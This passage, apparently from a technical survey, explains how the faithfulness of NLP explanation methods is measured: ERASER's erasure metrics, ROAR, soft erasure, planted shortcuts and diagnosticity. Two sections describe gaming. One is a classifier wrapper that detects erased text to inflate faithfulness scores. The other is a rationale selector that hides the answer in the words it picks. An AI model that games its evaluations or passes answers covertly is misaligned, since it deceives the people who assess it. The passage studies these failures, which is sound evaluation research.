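To avoid depending on one value of k, DeYoung and colleagues repeated the deletion for several amounts of text and averaged the results. They took this approach from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), who wanted an objective way to judge heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture by their importance to an image classifier. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek and colleagues ranked 9-by-9-pixel squares of an image by importance. Starting with the most important, they replaced the squares one by one with random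 pixel values and recorded the classifier's score for its original answer each time. If the heatmap is good, a graph of the score against the number of replaced squares should drop steeply, leaving a large area above the curve. They called their measure the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares in each image, about 16% of the picture, with random pixels, and repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the randomness. They also compared each heatmap with a random ordering of the squares. On one of their three image collections, heatmaps based on gradients did worse than the random order.

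Texts differ in length far more than these images did, so DeYoung and colleagues worked with percentages. They deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens by importance and calculated:

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, B

Here B is the number of percentages, or bins (five), and rₖ is the set of tokens up to and including bin k. For k = 0 the evaluator deletes nothing.

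In another invented example, the classifier gives a 400-word review a 0.90 probability of being favourable. Deleting the 4, 20, 40, 80 and 200 most important words lowers that probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. Including the drop of zero at k = 0, the AOPC is (0 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.60) / 6 = 1.42 / 6 ≈ 0.24.

The extra zero comes from the formula of Samek and colleagues, and not every implementation includes it. ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, averages only the drops, so it would give 1.42 / 5 ≈ 0.28 for the same review. Dividing by five or by six doesn't change which of two methods does better, but scores from a study that uses one can't be compared with scores from a study that uses the other.

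The bins are unevenly spaced, so the average isn't quite an area, despite its name. Three of the five concern the top 10% of words, so the score depends heavily on the effect of erasing a few words. If each stretch of the curve were weighted by its width, the average drop over the first half of the review would be about 0.41 instead of 0.24. The equal weights favour methods that rank a few decisive words first, which suits a tool meant to produce short highlights.

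The number of tokens in each bin also depends on the length of the text. In a CoS-E question of 28 tokens, 1% is about a quarter of a token and 5% is about one and a half, so the smallest bins delete one word or none. In a 4,800-token trial report, 1% is 48 tokens. The ferret library skips a bin if it selects the same tokens as the previous one, so that a single deletion isn't counted twice.

For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only the top 1%, 5% and so on of the tokens, and averages the drops in the same way. Keeping 1% of a text usually ruins the prediction whichever method ranked the tokens, so even a good explanation can have a high average. The average can only be interpreted by comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues computed a baseline by assigning random scores to the tokens, running the whole procedure on the resulting order, and averaging ten such runs.

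The full procedure runs the classifier at most eleven times per text: once on the full text, five times for comprehensiveness and five times for sufficiency. Deleting words one at a time, as Jain and Wallace did in their study of attention, would take several hundred runs for an average film review.

### Choices that change the numbers

Both scores use the probability of the class that the model predicted, even when the prediction was wrong. Suppose a classifier labels an unfavourable review "favourable" with a probability of 0.80 because it treats the phrase "a masterpiece of boredom" as praise. An explanation method highlights that phrase, and deleting it lowers the probability of "favourable" to 0.30. Comprehensiveness is 0.50, a good score for a method that found the cause of the mistake. If the score used the correct label instead, that label's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.70,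 and the same explanation would score −0.50.

The evaluator must also measure the same class before and after the deletion. Shanklin and colleagues' restatement of the scores keeps the class fixed at the model's original prediction. In the first invented example, with the eight words deleted, the classifier gives "favourable" 0.35 and so prefers "unfavourable", at 0.65. Subtracting 0.65 from the original probability of "favourable" would give 0.25 and hide the change in the predicted class.

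Shanklin and colleagues also note that the metric could use the raw score from which the model computes a probability. ERASER uses the probability, which makes changes in very confident models look small. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a drop of only 0.009, though the odds against the answer become ten times higher. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 counts about eleven times as much, though the odds change far less. Many classifiers are nearly certain of most of their answers, so comprehensiveness may underrate words that strongly influenced them.

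The evaluator also has to decide how to remove words. DeYoung and colleagues delete the tokens. Deletion was harmless for Zaidan and colleagues, whose classifier checked only which words a review contained, not their order. They warned that it could disturb systems that depend on grammar, and suggested replacing each word with a placeholder that the classifier treats as an unknown word. Recent classifiers do read words in order. Deleting "not" from "the acting is not good" gives them a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in their output reflects the new sentence as well as the loss of the word. A placeholder avoids this by marking the gap, but ordinary reviews don't contain placeholders.

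ferret lets the evaluator choose between the two. It switches to placeholders by itself for tasks in which the model labels every word, such as finding names in a text, where deletion would shift the words that the labels belong to. For sufficiency it puts the kept words back in their original order, since a list sorted by importance would be harder still for a model to read.

Scores can also be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the classifier became more confident after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the answer. The marked words may have been evidence for a different class. A method that ignores the direction of a word's influence can mark such words, because it ranks a word highly whether the word pushed the prediction up or down.

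Sufficiency is harder to interpret when it is negative, meaning that the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text. This usually happens because the deleted text contained evidence for another answer. If the classifier calls a mixed review favourable with a probability of 0.70, and the praise alone gets 0.95, sufficiency is −0.25. ERASER treats lower scores as better without a floor, so this rationale beats one that reproduces the original 0.70 exactly. ferret's code also marks lower as better but lists 0 as the best value. Zero seems the better target if the rationale should account for how sure the model was, but a rationale that only has to justify the chosen class can leave out the complaints.

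Averages over a dataset can hide negative scores. If a method scores 0.40 on one text and −0.40 on another, its average is zero, the same as for a method that marks words the classifier ignores.

### What ERASER found

DeYoung and colleagues applied the test to LIME, gradients and attention on all seven ERASER datasets. The three methods explained the same classifier within each dataset, so differences in their scores come from the explanations. The classifier used BERT for five datasets. The texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ were too long for BERT, so the classifier for those two used a recurrent network with an older kind of word representation.

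Each cell below gives AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better), then AOPC sufficiency (lower is better). The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the others.

| Dataset | Task score | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.081 / 0.487 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
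| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.006 / −0.128 | 0.046 / −0.138 | −0.002 / −0.023 | −0.001 / −0.026 |

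LIME scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in every dataset except Evidence Inference. On e-SNLI, deleting its top words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.437 on average, four times as much as deleting attention's top words. Attention was only slightly better than random on comprehensiveness in that dataset, and it was worse on sufficiency, meaning the classifier kept more of its confidence when it saw only randomly chosen words than when it saw only the words with the highest attention.

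On FEVER, attention and random scores gave nearly the same results, at 0.037 and 0.034 for comprehensiveness and 0.122 each for sufficiency. Some words in these texts did matter to the classifier, since deleting LIME's top words lowered the predicted probability by 0.212, while keeping only those words lowered it by just 0.014.

These results also show why a raw score needs the random baseline. LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 on e-SNLI was better than the 0.487 for random words (lower is better). Attention's 0.122 on FEVER was no better than chance, even though it looks much better than LIME's score.

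LIME had an advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores by altering the text and rerunning the classifier, which is nearly what an erasure test does. Samek and colleagues had considered this problem for the method that won their own comparison, and argued that it had no such advantage because its design principle did not involve erasing parts of the image. That argument doesn't apply to LIME. Its lead shows that it is good at finding words whose removal matters, which is close to what it was built to do. The gap between attention and random scores is less affected by this problem, since attention weights don't come from deleting words.

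Plausibility and faithfulness differ most sharply on BoolQ. Attention agreed with the human highlights far better than the other methods, with an AUPRC of 0.525 against about 0.07 for gradients, LIME and random scores. But deleting its top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.010. Evidence Inference shows the same pattern. Attention had an AUPRC of 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores, but a comprehensiveness of −0.002.

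Attention may not have misrepresented these two classifiers. With an F1 of 0.471 on yes/no questions, the BoolQ classifier did about as well as chance, and deleting LIME's best words from its input made a difference of only 0.028. The network may have learned to find the right passage without learning to read the answer from it. If its answers depended little on the text, no choice of words could have scored well. DeYoung and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the random baseline, and observed that models that did poorly at their task tended to rank words poorly, with only marginal differences between methods.

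Evidence Inference also shows that negative sufficiency scores can mean little when the classifier is weak. Even random words scored −0.026, so the classifier was slightly more confident when given fragments of a medical article than when given the whole article. Gradients scored −0.138, the best sufficiency in that row. Such a score may reflect how the classifier responds to short texts more than the quality of the explanation.

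But weak classifiers don't explain every near-tie with random scores. The FEVER classifier had an F1 of 0.870, yet attention did no better than random scores. On CoS-E, where the classifier chose the right one of five answers almost half the time, attention and gradients both came within 0.01 of random scores on sufficiency, although gradients did clearly better on comprehensiveness. An evaluator who reported only one of these two metrics would have judged gradients differently depending on which one they chose.

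DeYoung and colleagues made modest claims for these metrics. They said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they called their ranking a "results board", which gives no single score priority.

### Why some models received no faithfulness score

ERASER also included select-then-predict models, which DeYoung and colleagues took to be faithful by construction and did not score for faithfulness. They reasoned that anyone can see which words the answering part received. They added in a footnote that this argument assumes the selecting and answering parts are independent.

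Applying the formulas to such a model would also tell an evaluator little. The model answers from the rationale alone, so p(x) and p(r) are equal and sufficiency is 0 for every input. Computing comprehensiveness requires deleting the rationale. If the whole model then receives the remaining text, the selector picks a new rationale from it, and the score measures how much other evidence the text contained. If only the answering part receives it, that part has to judge a kind of input it never saw in training.

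Leaving out the scores meant relying on a model's design for faithfulness, and some of the benchmark's results strain this reliance. DeYoung and colleagues trained versions of Lei and colleagues' beer-review model with and without human highlights. On MultiRC, the version trained with highlights had a task F1 of 0.655 and a token F1 of 0.456 against human rationales. The version trained without them had a similar task F1 of 0.648, but its token F1 was 0.000, meaning its selections had no overlap with the passages people had marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues attributed this to a breakdown in training, yet under ERASER's rule both versions were equally faithful.

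## Checking that an erasure score can be trusted

A high comprehensiveness score may mean that the classifier relied on the marked words, but it can have other causes, which the evaluator has to rule out before calling the explanation faithful.

### Texts with holes in them

A classifier trained on whole reviews has not seen fragments such as "the plot drags but and". These fragments are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the classifier's confidence on them can be too high or too low. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes input reduction, a procedure that removes unimportant words from a text one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People did worse on the reduced texts than on the originals. The paper attributes the models' behavior to overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes. Every rationale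 will look comprehensive if a classifier's confidence collapses on any broken text, and sufficient if the classifier stays confident on fragments.

The paper's remedy was to fine-tune the models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced texts. This reduces the overconfidence, but it may also make a model uncertain about a short rationale that does contain the reason for its answer.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that an erasure score misleads its readers, who take it to reflect what the model learned from its data. A common objection is that when accuracy falls, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked information or met an unfamiliar kind of input. Hase, Xie and Bansal think this isn't quite the right complaint, because for a given trained model it is clear that removing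 the words changed the prediction, and a model trained on fragments would be a different model.

They imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure how much "dreadful" matters, the evaluator replaces it with a placeholder, so every importance score depends on the classifier's output for a lone placeholder. The training data contained no such input, so that output depends largely on the pretrained network, the training settings and the random seed. Suppose the placeholder's probability of being negative is 0.3 in one training run and 0.7 in another. If both runs rate "dreadful" at 0.95, its importance is 0.65 in the first and 0.25 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

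Some ways of removing words disrupt a model more than others. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, in five different ways, and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the resulting text was to the model. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the network's attention to the removed words or replaced them with BERT's mask placeholder. Deleting the words outright, as ERASER does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging over the possibilities was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it might be expected to produce the most natural texts.

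### Giving the model practice with erased text

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), avoids testing a model on a kind of input it never saw in training. An explanation method ranks the parts of every training and test input. The evaluator blanks out the top-ranked share of each input, trains a new model on the blanked training data, and records its accuracy on the blanked test data. Because this model was trained on blanked inputs, a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing parts carried information.

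ROAR's main drawback is its computing time. Results vary between training runs, so ROAR as first proposed trains five models for each explanation method and each amount of erasure. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five amounts with three runs each, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, the standard large image collection, so the comparison used the much smaller CIFAR-10.

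ROAR also tests a different model from the one the evaluator wanted to explain. If the original classifier ignored a word that the retrained one learns to use, erasing that word will lower the retrained model's accuracy and improve the score of an explanation that wrongly ranked the word as important to the original. ROAR cannot judge a single explanation either, because it needs rankings for the whole dataset. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that ROAR has a persistent "blurriness bias", so it can favour a smooth heatmap even when that heatmap is no more accurate.

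Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to text as Recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked the top-ranked words, retrained the model, ranked the remaining words again and masked more. A ranking counts as faithful if the retrained model does worse than one retrained with the same share of words masked at random. They tested four importance measures on eight datasets, with an older recurrent network and with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Whether a measure was faithful depended on both the model and the task, so a good result for one classifier is weak evidence that the measure will be faithful for another.

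Training with masks needs one training run instead of dozens. Hase and colleagues add to each batch a copy of every text that keeps a random 5% to 50% of its words, under the same label. The resulting models lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. They were more robust to erased text by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing words made almost no difference.

Mask training also changed the erasure scores. One of Hase and colleagues' explanation methods drew random sets of words and kept the set that scored best. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness was 0.56 with ordinary models and 0.32 with mask-trained ones. They conclude that erasure scores are easier to raise when text with words erased is unfamiliar to the model, because some set of words will push the model's confidence to an extreme. Mask training may also have taught the models to use whatever evidence remains,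 in which case part of the difference is a real change in how they decide. For integrated gradients on a natural language inference dataset, however, comprehensiveness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 with mask training.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines mask training with the recursive procedure. The evaluator masks the top 10% of tokens, recalculates the ranking on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until none are left. At each step, a statistical test checks that the masked text is still in-distribution for the model. The evaluator can measure faithfulness on a single text without retraining the model, but must compute the ranking about ten times. With LIME at a thousand runs per ranking, that is about ten thousand runs for one review. The initial mask training also requires access to train the model, so the method can't be used on a model that a company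 offers only through an interface.

### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid both retraining and outright deletion. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and soft erasure sets some of those numbers to zero at random. If aᵢ is the importance that an explanation method gives to word i, each number in the word's list survives with this probability:

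soft sufficiency: aᵢ

soft comprehensiveness: 1 − aᵢ

If "enchanting" has an importance of 0.9 and "the" has 0.2, soft comprehensiveness erases about 90% of the numbers in the first word's embedding and 20% in the second's. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a rationale length. Two methods that mark the same words but weight them differently get different scores, whereas whole-word ("hard") erasure would score them the same. The procedure needs no extra training, but the result depends on which numbers are randomly erased, and a word with most of its numbers missing is unlike the inputs the network was trained on, which had only mild erasure of this kind.

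A method could also get perfect soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness scores without singling out a word. If it gave every word an importance of 1, soft sufficiency would keep the whole text and soft comprehensiveness would erase all of it. In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, integrated gradients spread importance almost evenly over a sports report. Hard comprehensiveness was 0.186, about the same as for random scores, but soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and soft sufficiency was 0.962, where 1 is best. They take such cases as a sign that soft erasure handles evenly spread importance properly, but uniformly high importance scores would produce the same numbers.

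### What the classifier says when it reads nothing

An erasure score also depends on how the classifier behaves, regardless of the explanation being scored. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) scored human highlights by erasure on six datasets with four kinds of model. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, the highlights' comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the same highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler kinds of model.

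Some of the odd results came from WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. An inoffensive comment has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is empty. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the empty rationale was almost perfectly sufficient, with a confidence drop of only 0.029, because the classifier predicts "no attack" even on empty input.

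Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is the drop in confidence when the classifier goes from the full text to an empty one. Leaving aside their rule that negative drops count as zero, their formulas reduce to:

null difference = p(x) − p(empty text)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

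Both results are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the following invented example, a classifier is equally sure of its answers to two comments but leans towards "no attack" by default.

| | Comment labelled "no attack" | Comment labelled "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on an empty text | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Null difference | 0.10 | 0.80 |
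| Confidence without the rationale | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Comprehensiveness, raw → normalised | 0.07 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sufficiency, raw → normalised | 0.08 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.90 |

The raw comprehensiveness scores differ by a factor of eight, yet each rationale accounts for 70% of the probability the classifier could lose. The raw sufficiency scores are identical, but the first rationale supports the prediction hardly better than no text, while the second supports it nearly as well as the full text.

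In the real data, normalising removed a gap between the two labels on FEVER that the classifier's default answer had caused. Similar gaps remained on film reviews and MultiRC, so the classifier probably did use the evidence for the two labels differently. The formula fails when the classifier is as confident on an empty text as on the full one, because the null difference it divides by is then zero. An empty text is also about as far out of distribution as a text can be, so the baseline has the same problem that mask training was meant to solve. Carton and colleagues saw both scores fluctuate during training after accuracy had settled, so two saved versions of one classifier can give different results for the same highlights.

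### Words that stand in for each other

Erasing words one at a time, or in the order of their separate scores, assumes that each word contributes independently. Carton and colleagues found a WikiAttack comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had highlighted. The highlighted insult alone kept the classifier at full confidence, but deleting it lowered that confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult remained. An evaluator using only comprehensiveness would conclude that the classifier did not use the highlighted words.

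Good sufficiency with comprehensiveness near zero can therefore be a sign of redundant clues. Erasing both clues together would test this directly, but the evaluator has to know which two to erase. A 200-word text has 19,900 pairs of words, and there can be three clues instead of two.

Carton and colleagues propose a less demanding diagnosis called fidelity curves. The evaluator drops a growing share of the rationale's words at random and plots how fast sufficiency and comprehensiveness fall. If the rationale is redundant, meaning that it holds several clues that each suffice, sufficiency falls slowly because some clue usually survives. Comprehensiveness falls fast because a single clue returned to the remaining text restores the prediction. If the rationale is dependent, meaning that its words work only in combination, the pattern reverses. Human highlights in the three datasets of single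 texts, such as film reviews, looked redundant, while those in e-SNLI and MultiRC looked dependent. This makes sense for MultiRC, where each answer draws on several sentences.

Redundancy is also why Recursive ROAR recalculates its rankings. Once the first insult is removed, a new ranking can move the second to the top. Plain ROAR doesn't recalculate, and with completely redundant inputs the retrained model's accuracy may hold until all of them are removed.

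Another option is to score sets of words instead of scoring each word separately. Hase and colleagues built a search that starts from ten random sets of words, tries small changes to each set and keeps those that improve the score. It beat LIME on comprehensiveness by up to 21 points, and it can find both insults because it scores whole sets. But the search selects words to raise the score, so its high score is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

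### Raising the score without a better explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took the gap between whole and erased texts to its conclusion. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They trained a BERT model to recognise whether an input was a whole text, an explanation on its own, or the leftovers after someone had removed an explanation, and for which label. They then wrapped this detector around an ordinary classifier:

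- For a whole text, the system passes on the classifier's answer.
- For an explanation alone, it reports a confidence of 1 in the matching label.
- For leftovers, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

In their illustration, a classifier is 0.7 confident that a review is favourable and 0.4 confident once the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapped version reports 0 confidence when those words are removed, which raises the score to 0.7, the highest possible for this prediction. On real reviews, the predictions and highlighted words are the same as before, so users see no difference.

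On ERASER's film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the score of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without it. The trick worked even with an imperfect detector, whose accuracy ranged from 78% to nearly 100% across the datasets.

The wrapper changes the classifier, not the explanation method, so an evaluator who trains one classifier and compares several methods on it is safe from this trick. That classifier may still behave oddly on fragments. The danger is greater on a leaderboard that compares systems from different developers, and greatest when a developer trains a system to raise its score. Training would then reward any tendency to treat fragments differently, even if nobody deliberately built a detector.

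Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric that scores an explanation by how well a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the highlighted words. It should expose explanations that merely encode the predicted label, because the separate model wasn't trained on the code. Hsia and colleagues used only the classifier's prediction and highlighted the words in the review that occur most often under that label in the training data, relative to the other label. With ten words per review, the separate model still got 83.7% of the labels right, against 92.5% for the classifier on full texts. Hsia and colleagues counted a method as caught only if the gap exceeded ten points. They conclude that neither set of metrics can serve as a benchmark, though they leave open that a better definition will come, as it did for privacy after several failed attempts.

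### Planting a reason and looking for it

All these checks would be easier if the evaluator knew what the classifier had used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by planting the reason themselves. They took datasets of film reviews and online comments, copied some of the examples, inserted made-up tokens, and set each copy's label according to the tokens. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. There were three kinds of shortcut:

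- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: those tokens count only if a further special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They then verified that the models had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on a test set in which every example contained a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

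The evaluator can now take an explanation method's top-ranked token, or its top two for the two-token shortcuts, and count how many are planted. The results depended heavily on the model. For BERT, scoring each token by the size (L2 norm) of its gradient found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine tests and 87% in the worst. For a recurrent network, the same method found only about half in most tests, which for a two-token shortcut means roughly one of the two. Multiplying gradients by the input found all the planted tokens in the recurrent network's single-token tests, but only 35% in one of its two-token tests.

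LIME, the strongest method in the ERASER comparison, did worse than this version of gradients on BERT, finding between 59% and 100% of the planted tokens in its best general setting. It usually did better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" placeholder than with BERT's mask. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because the placeholder appeared during the model's fine-tuning and the mask did not, which would be the out-of-distribution problem again, inside an explanation method.

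Their protocol tests explanation methods only on shortcuts that consist of particular words. A method that finds a planted token may still miss the reasons behind an ordinary prediction, which are rarely so simple. But unlike erasure scores, the protocol provides a case in which the right answer is known in advance.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested the metrics themselves. They began from a disagreement: for one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four and another metric ranked it first. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity. If u and v are two explanations of the same prediction and F is a metric, then:

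diagnosticity of F = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

The estimate requires pairs in which explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, but no one can know which is more faithful without a metric. Chan and colleagues therefore used pairs in which u is very probably more faithful. They produced v by giving every word a random score between 0 and 1, unrelated to the model, and u by using LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients, or deletion of one word at a time. They prove that if the probability that u is more faithful exceeds 1 − ε in every pair, the estimate is off by less than ε.

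They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, one built on BERT and the other on a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older design. Of the six metrics, monotonicity adds words back from least to most important and checks whether confidence rises in step with importance. The correlation metric removes words one by one and compares the effect of each removal with the word's importance score. One decision-flip metric measures the share of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes, and the other checks whether removing the top word alone changes it.

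| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of words | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which ranked first and second and take little compute. Their lead over monotonicity is small, and the main argument against monotonicity is the compute it needs. The last metric scored only 8% because deleting one word seldom changes the label, so most pairs end in a tie, and a tie counts as a failure to prefer the better explanation.

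Even the best metric rated random scores at least as faithful as a real method in about a quarter of cases. The test may also favour erasure metrics, because word deletion and LIME are themselves close to erasure tests. Zhao and Aletras used only attention and gradient-based methods as the real methods, with normalised scores on four datasets, and found a diagnosticity of 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Soft erasure raised these to 0.529 and 0.462, a clear improvement, but random guessing without ties would give 0.5. Ties may explain part of the gap with the earlier study, since normalising turns every negative drop into zero. Zhao and Aletras also found that hard erasure was less diagnostic for long rationales, where a random selection already includes enough of the useful words.

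A metric could pass the test against random scores and still not show which of two serious methods is more faithful, which is what an evaluator usually wants to know. Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on a model simple enough to read a faithful explanation from directly, such as a linear one. Models with planted shortcuts would allow the same test on neural networks, where u would be an explanation that marks the planted tokens and v one that marks other plausible words.

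## Testing models built to answer only from their rationale

An erasure score is hard to trust because a classifier that has read the whole text must judge pieces of it. Select-then-predict models seem to avoid this problem because the predictor receives only the words that the selector picked, in training and in use, so it can't have used any others. DeYoung and colleagues called such models inherently faithful, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) called its own models faithful by construction. This is true of the predictor, but the selector reads the whole text.

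### Training the two parts together

For each review, training the beer-review model of Lei and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. The training procedure draws a selection at random from those probabilities.
3. The predictor reads only the selected words and outputs a rating.
4. The procedure computes the cost (the rating error plus the penalties for long and scattered selections) and adjusts both parts to lower it.

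Adjusting the selector is the difficult part. The average review has 145 words and so 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to average over. Lei and colleagues used a technique from reinforcement learning known as REINFORCE. If p(z) is the probability that the selector gives to selection z, then:

gradient of expected cost = Σ cost(z) × ∇p(z) = Σ p(z) × cost(z) × ∇log p(z)

The last expression is an average weighted by probability, so a few random draws can estimate it.

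Suppose the model only has to decide whether to select "enchanting", which it does with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.02 with the word and 0.30 without it, so the true gradient is 0.02 − 0.30 = −0.28, and training should raise the probability. A draw that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and a draw that omits it gives −0.30 / 0.5 = −0.60. The two average to −0.28, but each is far off and the first has the wrong sign.

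This noise makes training unreliable. When Jain and colleagues trained a BERT version five times on sentences labelled by sentiment, changing only the random seed, its F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. The model also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to fix the length of its selections.

### Training them separately

Jain and colleagues proposed a simpler method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), whose parts are trained separately. FRESH first trains a classifier on full texts and uses that classifier's attention or gradients to score each word. An extractor then keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage of k words with the highest total score. Finally, FRESH trains a new classifier on the extracted text alone.

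Scores such as attention don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the final classifier receives only the extracted words. With 30% of each film review, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full review and 0.87 for the jointly trained model. On the sentiment sentences it reached 0.81, compared with 0.90 and 0.74 for those two models, and varied by only 0.02 between seeds. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that FRESH doesn't readily explain why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier used it.

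### Accuracy and agreement in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues did not score these models for faithfulness, so their results show only how well the models did the task and how closely their selections matched human highlights. Each cell below gives the task score (accuracy for CoS-E, F1 for the other datasets), followed by token F1 against the highlights. The pipeline's two parts were trained separately, using human highlights.

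| Dataset | Lei and colleagues' model, with highlights | The same model, labels only | BERT pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.733 / 0.701 |
| FEVER | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.477 / 0.331 | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.344 / 0.519 |
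| BoolQ | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.468 |

Agreement with human highlights is a poor guide to accuracy here. On CoS-E, the pipeline had the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy. On FEVER, training Lei and colleagues' model without highlights reduced agreement from 0.234 to zero but the task score by only 0.001. A selector that picked the whole text would have overlapped with the highlights, so this one must have picked nothing, or only words that nobody had marked. The predictor still did fairly well, perhaps because some claims are easy to judge without the evidence, or because the selector's choice of words encoded the answer.

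### Answers hidden in the selection

The selector can work out the answer itself and signal it through the words it picks, like the comma-picking selector of Jacovi and Goldberg. Training might lead to this because a signal can incur a smaller penalty than real evidence. In the review "The plot drags, but the romance was enchanting", the selector could pass on "the romance was enchanting", which is four words with two switches between selected and unselected text, or just the comma, which is one token with two switches. With a penalty of 0.01 for each selected token and each switch, the total is 0.06 for the phrase and 0.03 for the comma.

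Suppose the predictor has learned that a comma means "positive". It then gets the rating right whether the rationale is a comma or an informative phrase, and the comma incurs a smaller length penalty. The comma is all the predictor read, but a reader can't learn from it why the review counts as positive.

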